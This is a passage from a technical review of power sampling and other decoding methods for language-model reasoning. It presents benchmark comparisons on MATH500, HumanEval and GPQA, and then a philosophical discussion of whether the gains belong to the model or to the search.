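The first part is low-temperature sampling. The factor ζ(v) is close to 1 if the model is nearly certain how the text continues after v, and small if many continuations are possible. In the example, "b" always follows "a", so ζ(a) is 1, while ζ(b) is 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 1/8.

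Ji and colleagues illustrate why this might help reasoning. In their example, a model asked for 2 + 2 starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning the other 40%. It is right 55% of the time after a guess and 95% after a plan, so plain sampling is right 71% of the time. A temperature of 0.25 raises this only to 74%, because it makes the model guess more often. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the model is right 86% of the time.

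The result depends on the plan having only one wording. If the model could word it in ten equally likely ways, each correct planned answer would have a probability of 0.038 instead of 0.38, and the fourth power of that probability would be 10,000 times smaller. Power sampling would then almost always produce a guess and would be right 69% of the time, slightly less often than plain sampling. Real derivations can be worded in many ways, so the probability of a whole text depends on how standard its wording is as well as how sound its reasoning is.

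### Rewriting from a random point

Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so drawing directly from the power distribution is impossible. Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings, a statistical method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts. The sum cancels out of that ratio. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Extend the text by a block of up to 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.25.
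2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything from there to the end, at the same temperature.
3. Accept or reject the new version under the rule below. After a rejection, the old version stays.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten attempts, then add the next block.

The probability of accepting a change from text y to text y′ is:

A = min{1, [p(y′)^α × q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α × q(y′ | y)]}

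Here q(y′ | y) is the probability that rewriting y from the chosen position produces y′, and q(y | y′) is the probability of the reverse change. The p terms favour the more probable text. The q terms correct for the rewriting step, which produces some texts more often than others. In the two-token example, the rule always accepts a complete rewrite of "ba" as "ab" but accepts the reverse only one time in eight.

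With enough attempts, the texts would follow the power distribution exactly. Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH500 stopped improving after about ten attempts per block, but this does not show that the texts followed the power distribution by then.

The rewriting takes a lot of computation. Each attempt rewrites half of the existing text on average, so with N attempts per block, blocks of B tokens and an answer of T tokens, the algorithm generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as normal decoding. For the average MATH500 answer, that is 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or 8.84. The multiplier grows with answer length and would reach 40 at the 3,072-token limit. Ji and colleagues measured an average of 2.5 minutes per MATH500 question for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

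### Gains over low temperature

Karan and Du compared power sampling with plain sampling, sampling at a temperature of 0.25, and versions of the same models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described above. Phi-3.5-mini is instruction-tuned, and the two Qwen models are base models.

| Model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
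|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
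| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Lowering the temperature alone gives most of the improvement that power sampling does. On MATH500, it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains, with no extra computation. Any case for sampling whole answers must therefore be based on the remaining 5.8 points.

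Power sampling's largest lead over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is mostly due to the trained model's poor score. Training on mathematics had lowered the model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, and low-temperature sampling also beat the trained model by 45 points.

Later repetitions produced smaller gains. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's sampler eight times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It averaged 72.1% on MATH500, 55.1% on HumanEval and 33.9% on GPQA, all below the scores Karan and Du published, which came from single runs. The GPQA score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of the sampler's accuracy on that test.

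Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Reasoning with Sampling*, which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper. They ran five models repeatedly and averaged the results. Karan and Du's sampler beat low temperature by 2.2 to 5.1 points on MATH500 and 2.1 to 4.0 on HumanEval. On the 2026 AIME it gained 1.2 to 3.1 points, though no model reached 10%. On GPQA the two methods were level on average. The benefit over low temperature is small but fairly consistent in mathematics and programming.

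Power sampling preserves variety better than reinforcement learning does. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du found that its pass@k was well above that of the model trained with reinforcement learning for k greater than 1. It was also above the base model's until the two curves met at large k. This fits the idea that power sampling makes the base model more likely to solve problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

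Ji and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their own power sampler, up to k = 16. They also measured the share of repeated answers among eight attempts at each of 100 questions. It was 83.3% for the trained model, 62.5% for power sampling and 58.3% for low-temperature sampling.

### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a reward r(y) and a penalty of strength β, the best possible result is a known formula:

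π*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor before rescaling, however improbable the answer was. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that the power distribution is the solution for a different reward, β(α − 1) × log p(y). Power sampling is thus equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that increases with the probability the model already assigns to an answer. Unlike a reward based on an answer key, this one adds no information about which answers are right.

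Audrey Huang and colleagues had studied the same self-reward in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). Maximising it completely corresponds to an infinite α, which leaves only the most probable answer. According to Talwar and colleagues, Huang's group found that maximising the self-reward consistently improved accuracy over greedy decoding across a range of benchmarks.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, work out exactly when more sharpening helps. For one question, let P be the probability of a correct answer under the power distribution. As α increases, P changes at the rate

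dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the wrong ones, with both averages taken under the current power distribution. Sharpening helps while δ is positive and hurts when it is negative.

The sign of δ can change as α grows, because δ approaches the gap between the most probable correct answer and the most probable wrong one. If correct answers are more probable on average but the single most probable answer is wrong, accuracy first rises and eventually falls.

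Xiao and colleagues tested exponents (α) from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 questions. One question needed α = 16 for its best score, while another reached perfect accuracy at α = 2. On average, using a fixed exponent scored below using the best exponent for each question, by 17 points at α = 4 and 13 points at α = 2. They picked the best exponents after seeing the scores, which somewhat exaggerates both gaps.

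### The pull towards short answers

Whole-text probability favours short answers, as it did when Wang and Zhou ranked PaLM-2 Large's paths by total probability. Suppose a model can give a three-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token, or a 50-token derivation with a probability of 0.9 per token. Although each token in the derivation is more probable, its total probability is only 0.0052, compared with 0.125 for the short answer. The short answer is therefore about 24 times as probable, and with α = 4 this ratio rises to about 350,000.

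Long answers can make up for this if there are enough of them. About 24 different derivations of that kind would together match the short answer at α = 1, but it would take about 350,000 at α = 4.

In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found an extreme case in machine translation. They searched exhaustively for the output with the highest probability under an English–German model, and for more than half of the sentences it was an empty translation. Ordinary beam search had hidden the problem because it usually failed to find the most probable output.

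Karan and Du's sampler did not shorten answers. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers averaged 600 tokens under plain sampling and 679 under power sampling, close to the 671 of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Either very short answers were too improbable in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to matter, or the sampler did not get close enough to the power distribution to find them.

The original code contained an additional bias towards short texts. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, noticed that once a text had ended early, later rewrites ran only as far as its current end, so an answer could get shorter but never longer. They corrected this by letting every rewrite continue up to a fixed limit.

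### Samplers that miss their target

Talwar and colleagues argue that existing samplers do not reach the power distribution with any realistic amount of computation. When Karan and Du's algorithm rewrites a long stretch of text, the log-probabilities of the old and new versions typically differ by tens. A difference of ten means that one version is about 22,000 times as probable as the other, before the exponent α is applied. As α increases, the acceptance rule therefore becomes a test of whether the new text is more probable. In runs of 400 attempts, the sampler increasingly got stuck on one high-probability text instead of moving among several.

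They found a different failure in Power-SMC, a faster method that Azizi and colleagues proposed in 2026. It develops many partial answers in parallel, gives each a weight and periodically replaces low-weight answers with copies of the others. When it started with 64 partial answers, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight answers still mattered. The final answers came from only six beginnings.

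If these samplers mainly pick out probable text, a simpler selection rule should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested several versions of best-of-N on low-temperature samples. One kept the answer with the highest total log-probability, and another the answer with the highest average per token. A third wrote 16 answers in parallel, kept the four most probable every 64 tokens and copied them to restore the number. The table gives scores on MATH500:

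| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with periodic copying | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
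| Fine-tuning towards the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Power-SMC beat low temperature by 7.5 points on the base model, and periodic copying recovered 6.9 of them. It also recovered all of the lead on the instruction-tuned model and 3.9 of 4.9 points on Phi-3.5-mini. Selecting by total log-probability did worse than low temperature on the base model, as expected of a rule that favours short answers.

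On GPQA, neither method improved much on low-temperature sampling. Across all three models, Power-SMC scored within 1.5 points of it, and best-of-N with periodic copying scored below it.

Talwar and colleagues report only the diagnostic runs for Karan and Du's sampler and do not include it in these accuracy tests. The results show that a simple search can replace Power-SMC on MATH500, which makes a similar explanation plausible for Karan and Du's sampler but does not prove it.

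The last row of the table comes from a more direct test of the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned each model so that its ordinary low-temperature samples would follow that distribution as closely as possible. Because they started from low-temperature sampling, the training only had to supply the missing factor ζ. They could also measure how close the model was to the power distribution, which the other samplers don't allow.

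On the base model, this closer approximation produced very short, useless answers. The cruder samplers seem to avoid this problem because their approximations remain far from the target. The instruction-tuned models did not have the problem either, and instruction tuning gives a model a stronger tendency to write answers of an appropriate length.

The results on those models were mixed. On Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuning scored three points below Power-SMC on MATH500. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning scored higher than every other method, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 35.1% on GPQA for low temperature. Talwar and colleagues conclude that power sampling is valuable for finding probable text rather than for following the power distribution faithfully. This conclusion fits the collapse of the base model, but the instruction-tuned Qwen model did best when it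 followed the distribution most closely.

Fine-tuning with mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised the pass@k of the instruction-tuned Qwen model on MATH500 at large k, whereas stronger sharpening lowered it. Talwar and colleagues take the gain as a sign of knowledge that the model has but rarely shows. The gain is interesting because sharpening normally narrows the range of answers. But fine-tuning changed the model's weights, so the result does not show that a decoding algorithm could get the same answers from the original model.

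### Better samplers and stricter controls

Several groups have tried to sample from the power distribution more efficiently. Their comparisons also test whether the gains come only from extra computation.

Ji and colleagues estimate the factor ζ directly instead of rewriting. At each stage, their method considers eight candidate continuations, samples eight possible futures for each and favours the candidates whose futures are most probable. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored 75.8% on MATH500, one point above the published result for Karan and Du's sampler, and took 0.22 minutes per question instead of 2.5. Talwar and colleagues object that the futures differ so much in probability that the most probable one dominates the average, which would make the method another search for likely text.

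In Ji and colleagues' paper, choosing the most probable of 32 answers from the same model scored 68.4% on MATH500, slightly below a single low-temperature answer. The ranking method may explain why this seems to contradict Talwar and colleagues, who also found that best-of-N helped little when it ranked answers by total log-probability. Ji and colleagues don't specify whether they ranked by the total, but if they did, their control was unusually weak.

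A majority vote over 16 answers did much better. It scored 78.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, more than either power sampler and slightly more than reinforcement learning. But with Qwen2.5-7B the vote scored 67.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.8% for Ji and colleagues' sampler, and on GPQA the sampler beat the vote on all three models in their main comparison.

Guo and colleagues instead save computation by rewriting only where the model was uncertain. Their method measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities and skips blocks where the entropy never rises above a threshold. In the remaining blocks, it starts rewrites near the uncertain tokens and compares five new versions at a time.

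Over eight runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the more accurate version averaged 74.4% to 74.6% on MATH500 at the recommended thresholds, compared with 72.1% for the original sampler. It was only slightly faster. A version that rewrites only the current block averaged 73.0% to 73.8% and was more than three times as fast. On HumanEval and GPQA, neither version was significantly more accurate at those thresholds, though both were faster.

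The paper's headline scores are higher because they are the best single-run results over several thresholds. On GPQA, for instance, the headline score is 42.4%, while the average over eight runs with the same threshold is 35.7%.

Zhou and colleagues also cut at uncertain points, because they argue that a solution contains a few important decisions followed by many routine steps. For example, the first sentence of a proof might determine whether it uses induction or contradiction. The original sampler cuts at random, so once the text is 600 tokens long, only one cut in 60 falls within the first ten tokens, and the sampler mostly rewrites details. Their method cuts more often where the entropy has just jumped, and its acceptance rule corrects for this, so the target distribution stays the same.

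To check that these positions matter, they rewrote MATH500 solutions 16 times from each chosen point. The number of different final answers averaged 63% of the number of rewrites after large jumps in entropy, compared with 47% after the smallest jumps.

The new cuts raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on MATH500 to 79.0%, from 73.1% with random cuts, though Zhou and colleagues' own version of Power-SMC scored 78.9%. Most of the other gains were smaller. On Phi-4-mini, MATH500 accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

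Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with best-of-N at about the same number of generated tokens, ranking answers by average log-probability to avoid favouring short ones. Their sampler scored higher than best-of-N with plain samples in all six comparisons and with low-temperature samples in five. This is good evidence that rewriting an answer can beat choosing among finished ones. It does not show whether the power distribution itself matters, because they did not test against Talwar and colleagues' strongest control, best-of-N with periodic copying.

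Theodoropoulos and colleagues run several chains at once with different exponents to keep the sampler from getting stuck. Chains with low exponents move freely between different solutions, while those with high exponents concentrate on probable ones. The method regularly proposes swapping the texts of neighbouring chains. It always makes the swap if the chain with the lower exponent holds the more probable text, and sometimes does so otherwise. The answer comes from the chain with the highest exponent.

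They tested newer models that reason well by default. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming contest problems, and "longer single chain" means one chain with as many generated tokens as the linked chains.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Longer single chain | Linked chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.9% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
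| GPQA | 55.8% | 57.6% | 59.1% | 60.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 72.7% | 73.3% | 75.3% | 78.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.1% | 53.5% | 54.9% | 58.4% |

On this model, ordinary power sampling no longer clearly helped with mathematics competitions, but it still raised the programming score by five points. The linked chains scored highest on every test, although they beat the longer single chain by only about two questions on each of GPQA and AIME.

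Theodoropoulos and colleagues also ran the same number of chains without swaps and picked the most probable answer. This scored 86.0% on MATH500, two points below the chains with swaps, which suggests that swapping helps. A majority vote over the chains without swaps scored 87.4% on MATH500 and 80.0% on AIME, about the same as a single answer from the chains with swaps. Combining swaps with a majority vote raised the scores to 90.0% and 81.7%.

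### Choosing the exponent for each question

Xiao and colleagues use their formula to adjust α separately for each question. The formula requires knowing which answers are correct, so they use agreement among answers as a substitute. Their method draws a batch of answers and checks whether those that agree with many others also have higher log-probabilities. If they do, it raises α, and if they have lower ones, it lowers α. This can go wrong when most of the answers share the same mistake, because the method then treats the mistake as correct.

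With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at a fixed exponent of 4. But the method takes a majority vote over the answers drawn at its final exponent, while the fixed-exponent score is for single answers. Ji and colleagues had already reached 78.9% by voting over 16 answers without adapting anything, so voting could explain more than half of the 6.6-point difference.

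The results on a model already trained with reinforcement learning are harder to attribute to voting. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 49.2% on MATH500 with ordinary decoding. Ji and colleagues found that a 16-answer vote left that score unchanged, while their power sampler raised it by one percentage point. Xiao and colleagues' method raised it to 54.9%. Comparing that method with a vote at a fixed exponent, using the same number of answers, would show how much of the gain comes from adjusting the exponent.

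## Does the gain belong to the model or to the search?

Karan and Du see the gains from power sampling as evidence that base models can do much more than they usually show, and Wang and Zhou draw a similar conclusion from branching. A sceptic could accept all their scores and still object that the gains come from the search, not the model. The disagreement is partly about what it means to have an ability that seldom shows. Philosophers have debated a closely related question since the 1920s, using fragile glasses and electrical wires as examples.

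### Dispositions and masks

A disposition is a property that concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone struck it. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if and only if it would do it in those circumstances. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that AI capabilities are dispositions too. On their view, a system's mathematical ability is how likely it would be to solve problems of varying difficulty, and a benchmark score only samples that ability.

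Under the simple analysis, the answer depends on whether the decoder counts as part of the circumstances. The base version of PaLM-2 Large gets most school arithmetic problems wrong with greedy decoding and most of them right with chain-of-thought decoding, so it is disposed to answer them correctly only when the circumstances include the second decoder. The weights are the same in both cases, and the analysis gives no reason to treat either result as the model's real ability.

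Mark Johnston in 1992 and Alexander Bird in 1998 described a case that seems to favour the more generous verdict. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break if someone struck it, yet it still seems fragile. The packing blocks the process by which the blow would break the glass, but leaves the glass itself unchanged. Johnston called such an obstacle a mask, and Bird called it an antidote.

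Greedy decoding looks like a mask in this sense. In the toy model from the first section, a correct calculation starts with "3". The probabilities after "3" are the same under every decoder, but greedy decoding never picks "3", so the calculation never starts.

Other kinds of interference can make an ability appear where there was none. In a 1994 example by C. B. Martin, a device connected to a dead wire makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, but only because the test changes it. Training a model further to bring out an ability carries the same risk, because the training may create the ability. David Lewis proposed asking instead what an object would do if it kept the relevant intrinsic properties during the test. For a language model, that means keeping the weights fixed, as all six methods do.

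Lewis also imagined a "Hater of Styrofoam", who hears the sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a decoder that looks up answers in an answer key would make the model's output correct without the model having the ability.

The comparison with packing is imperfect because a glass can be unwrapped, whereas a model's logits produce no text until some rule picks the tokens. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 comes closest to showing the model without the influence of a decoding method, because it reproduces the model's own probabilities. Yet on Mistral-7B, random sampling at ordinary settings did even worse than greedy decoding. The main reason the worked solutions didn't appear was the model's own strong tendency to answer immediately.

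If that tendency is a mask, it is inside the model, and philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal to the object. Sungho Choi considers an object that has the same microstructure as a fragile glass, but also an internal property that would destroy that microstructure as soon as something struck the object. Choi denies that the object is fragile, a view that Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and others have criticised. Applied to PaLM-2, Choi's position suggests that the model is disposed only to continue reasoning that something else has started, and not to reason when asked a question.

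### Counting the cases

Some philosophers avoid the problem of masks by making the circumstances more specific. They say the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not when struck with it. The equivalent for language models would be to speak only of what a model can do under a named decoder.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, object that greater precision is not enough. They imagine a sturdy concrete block with an "Achilles' heel". It survives almost any fall, but if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it. Specifying that fall precisely doesn't make the block fragile. A crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one peculiar fall.

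They propose that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. A fragile glass breaks in many possible falls, and the block in almost none. The proposal also explains how one thing can be more fragile than another, which an all-or-nothing condition cannot.

A language model's measured accuracy depends on which draws are counted. The invented model in the section on chain-of-thought decoding is right in 22.8% of ordinary draws but in 90% of those that start with reasoning.

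The account also leaves open how large a suitable proportion is. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, asks what the proportion should be suitable for. She notes that a typical fragile object may break in at least 70% of the cases where someone drops it, but in fewer than 1% of all the situations it could be in, since in most of those it is stored away or handled carefully. It still counts as fragile because sturdy objects break in even fewer. For the same reason, comparing models is safer than setting a threshold for having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred draws is more disposed to solve it than one that succeeds once in a million, wherever the threshold is set.

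Vetter also considers an object that has a 1% chance of surviving any fall. It is not strictly true of any kind of fall that the object would break, yet it is surely fragile. She suggests treating every complete course of events as a separate case, so that 99% of the cases end in breakage. Random sampling has the same structure, so applying her suggestion to it means counting each draw as a case. The success rate per draw, which researchers estimate by sampling repeatedly, is then already the relevant proportion, the share of cases that end in success.

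According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the proportional account point out that proportions among infinitely many cases are very hard to compare. Part of this difficulty disappears for a language model, because the model assigns each possible text a probability and a benchmark has a finite list of questions. But there is no agreed way to weight decoders. Without one, the share of all decoders under which a model succeeds is undefined, because every sensible decoder has endless variants that produce nonsense.

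Researchers can still check how widely a success holds across reasonable settings and questions. A correct answer that appears only at one exponent, on one question, is weak evidence that the ability belongs to the model. Chain-of-thought decoding provides stronger evidence because a single rule with the same ten openings raised accuracy across a whole benchmark.

### When a machine-learning model has a capability

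Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this philosophical work to language models. They identify the model with the function that turns a list of tokens into logits. They treat the decoder, the prompt and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as background conditions. Their running example is Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may have this ability even if he fails in a badly lit room, and the decoder is like the lighting.

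They start from what they take to be the usual view among machine-learning researchers, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. This view is too generous, because reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might be picking out the most worn vases, which in this collection happen to be the forgeries. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer "What is 23 + 34?" even if it can't add.

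They therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if there are background conditions under which, across many questions, it succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call producing such output "trying", without implying that the model has a will. In their behavioural test, they check whether the output changes when the task changes, such as when 24 replaces 23, but stays the same when only the wording changes, such as when "plus" replaces "+".

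On this account, a model that succeeds only under an unusual decoder can still fully have the ability. Harding and Sharadin list changes to the sampling procedure among the ways to improve performance without changing capability. They think a chain-of-thought prompt makes a model's attempts succeed more often, and branching plausibly works the same way. PaLM-2's wrong direct answers are then like Kevin's mistakes in bad light, and the figure that matters is the 63.2% it reached in better conditions. Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold for reliability because they say it depends on the capability. Hate speech, for example, may be a concern even if the model produces it in only one situation.

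An average like 63.2% also doesn't show how difficult a task must be before the model fails. Voudouris and colleagues compare benchmark averages to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in eight objects, including chocolate and a hand, and reporting the share that reacted. They recommend varying a task's difficulty systematically and recording how the chance of success changes. Wang and Zhou's coin-flip problems come close to such a test. Chain-of-thought decoding raised accuracy to 94% with two people, but with three or four it stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the model can follow two flips, although greedy decoding partly hid this, and that it has no clear ability to follow four.

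The requirement about explanation also shows what was wrong with DoLa's scores on TruthfulQA. Da Silva and colleagues traced much of the gain to scoring that rewarded longer answers. Padding a false answer could therefore change which answer wins without making it any truer. A preference for length explains the choices better than an attempt to pick the true answer does. Likewise, a shift towards "yes" explains part of the gain from contrastive decoding in image models.

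### The objection that every model can produce every text

One objection to treating the decoder as a background condition is that if an ability is whatever some decoder can bring out, every model has every ability. Softmax never gives zero, so every model gives some probability to every correct answer. For any answer, there is also a decoder that would produce it, for instance by adding 1,000 to the logit of each correct token.

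Harding and Sharadin discuss an imaginary model named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. It could produce any text that a real model produces, but they argue that it has almost no abilities, because it does nothing reliably.

That answers the question for an ordinary decoder, but not for one that may contain an answer key, because UNIFORM is perfectly reliable with the key. Even the behavioural test would not detect the key, since a complete key gives new answers when the numbers change and the same answers when only the wording changes. This case fails only the broader requirement about the best explanation, because the key explains the answers, not UNIFORM.

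A natural reply is to count only decoders that do not know the answer. This excludes the use of an answer key, and therefore pass@k as a measure of what the model can deliver. It also excludes Sok and colleagues' experiment, where the forced first token came from the correct answer.

The same rule must also work across many questions. This requirement excludes the 17 points Xiao and colleagues gained by picking the best exponent for each question after seeing the scores.

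UNIFORM could still satisfy both conditions if paired with a program that checks proofs. The program stores no answers and works for any theorem, and together they would eventually find every proof. But the search would take absurdly long, so the amount of computation has to be limited as well.

Any limit on how much search to allow will be somewhat arbitrary. The searches described so far range from ten paths per question to more than a thousand draws. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as impossible for a model if the model's chance of solving it is practically zero, and as within its capability if that chance exceeds a threshold δ, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Problems in between are the frontier of the model's learning. Since δ can be anything above 0 and up to 1, two researchers could still classify the same model differently.

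*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) classifies capabilities by the method needed to produce them rather than the resources required. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Performance must also be significantly above a baseline and hold up under small changes to the question and the prompt. Testing decoders with such changes would also help, since it would reveal settings that work only with one phrasing.

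These restrictions are not enough, even together. Suppose a decoder contains a calculator that reads the question, works out the sum and forces the model to write the result. The decoder stores no answers, works for every sum and uses almost no compute, but the ability to add belongs to the calculator.

Another test is therefore to keep the decoder and replace the model with UNIFORM. The calculator would still be right every time. Chain-of-thought decoding would produce ten strings of random tokens, with no basis for choosing among them. Contrastive decoding would also fail, because with UNIFORM as the expert, every token passes the mask and the subtraction favours the token to which the amateur assigns the lowest probability. The subtraction alone therefore cannot produce the arithmetic in O'Brien and Lewis's results, although the amateur helps to select it.

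### How much information a selection carries

One way to measure how much a decoder contributes is to count bits of information. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among ten conveys at most about 3.3 bits and a choice among 1,024 at most 10. Singling out a text to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits.

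Singling out a particular 50-token solution takes about 830 bits for UNIFORM with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and about 10 bits for a model that produces that solution once in a thousand draws. By this measure, the model's weights account for the other 820 bits.

That figure overstates the model's contribution, because most of those bits go towards writing grammatical English and plausible mathematics. A fluent solution with a wrong answer would require nearly as many. A fairer comparison is with the information in the answer. An AIME answer is one of a thousand whole numbers, so it takes just under 10 bits to specify. Someone with the answer key could supply all of that information by picking the best of 1,024 attempts, but at most a third of it by picking the best of ten. Ten random guesses would include the right number only 1% of the time. A success among ten branches is therefore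 much stronger evidence of the model's ability than a success among a thousand draws.

These limits apply to a selector who knows the answer. The confidence score, a majority vote and the power distribution bring in no outside knowledge of the particular question, because they depend only on the question, the model's weights and some random numbers. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and Block (2024) write that models that learn from their own judgements likewise cannot create information they don't already contain. They explain the gains by observing that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them.

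Settings can still add general knowledge of the task. Chuang and colleagues used labelled questions to choose one of at most four blocks of layers for DoLa, a choice that conveys at most 2 bits of information for an entire benchmark. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) goes further by using labels for 1% of the test questions to help build its selection rule. A classifier trained on thousands of marked answers can carry far more information.

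The number of bits a decoder supplies limits how much it can reveal about each answer, but not how much the score can rise. Even one bit of general knowledge can raise a score considerably. Yin and colleagues' crude rule of answering "yes" to near-ties added 2.5 points, although it supplied little more information than that the model said "no" too often. The instruction "Let's think step by step" also contains very little information, yet it more than doubled PaLM-2's arithmetic score.

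The argument also doesn't show that the model does the reasoning. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, and a program with enough time could find it without outside information by searching the possible continuations. But nobody would say that the rules can play chess. Similarly, a model's weights might determine the right answer even if finding it depends mostly on the search.

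How much the search contributes depends on how much the model writes without help. In chain-of-thought decoding, the model writes everything after the first token, so the search only has to pick a good path from ten. In power sampling, the final answer may combine parts of several rewrites, although the model wrote every part and the acceptance rule depends only on how probable the text is. A decoder that built a proof by taking single correct steps from thousands of failed attempts would deserve much more of the credit, even if the model wrote every step.

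### Treating the model and decoder as one system

Another response is that the ability belongs to the model and the decoder together. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a base model and the same model with a system prompt, a sampling strategy and safety filters are different systems with different dispositions. They compare the second system to a glass in a protective box. A researcher may study either the glass alone or the glass and box together, but has to specify which.

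This view has the advantage of treating all decoders alike. Greedy decoding is also a rule that someone added to the model, so a greedy score measures the model and decoder together, just as a power-sampling score does. There may be no clear answer to what the model can do "by itself".

But attributing the whole gain to the combination of model and decoder doesn't explain why a decoder helps one model and not another. Researchers can investigate this by changing one part at a time. When Da Silva and colleagues kept DoLa and changed the model, almost all of the gain disappeared, so it must have depended on something peculiar to a few early models. When O'Brien and Lewis kept the 65B expert and replaced the amateur with a fully trained LLaMA-7B, their gain turned into a small loss. Because a gain can depend on how the parts interact, it may not make sense to ask what share of it is due to each.

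Harding and Sharadin think the boundary of a model is largely a matter of convention. They suggest that any component that stays fixed in every evaluation may count as part of the model, and that building a sufficiently complex system around a model creates a new model. By that standard, GPT-6.2's sampling rule is arguably part of the model for outside researchers, since OpenAI does not let them change it. An open-weight model's sampling rule is not, because anyone who downloads the weights can replace it.

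This difference matters for safety. Harding and Sharadin describe a perfect content filter as a mask. The company's product cannot produce the harmful text, but the model still has the general ability. A developer who publishes the weights gives other people the model without the filter, so an evaluation of those weights needs to cover decoders that the developer would never use.

### The six methods compared

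The table shows how each method does on these tests. A tuned plain baseline means greedy decoding or ordinary sampling with well-chosen settings. Corrected scoring includes any later check on how the researchers read, graded or averaged the answers.

| Method | What it reweights or selects | Outside information | Tuned plain baseline | Equal compute | Corrected scoring | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
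| Chain-of-thought decoding | Forces ten first tokens, then selects by answer confidence | Rules for finding answers and discarding bad paths | Survives without a prompt, but a one-line prompt often does as well or better | Beats a vote on two models, loses on Phi-1.5 | Often shrinks when the model restates its answer | Survives on base models, smaller after tuning |
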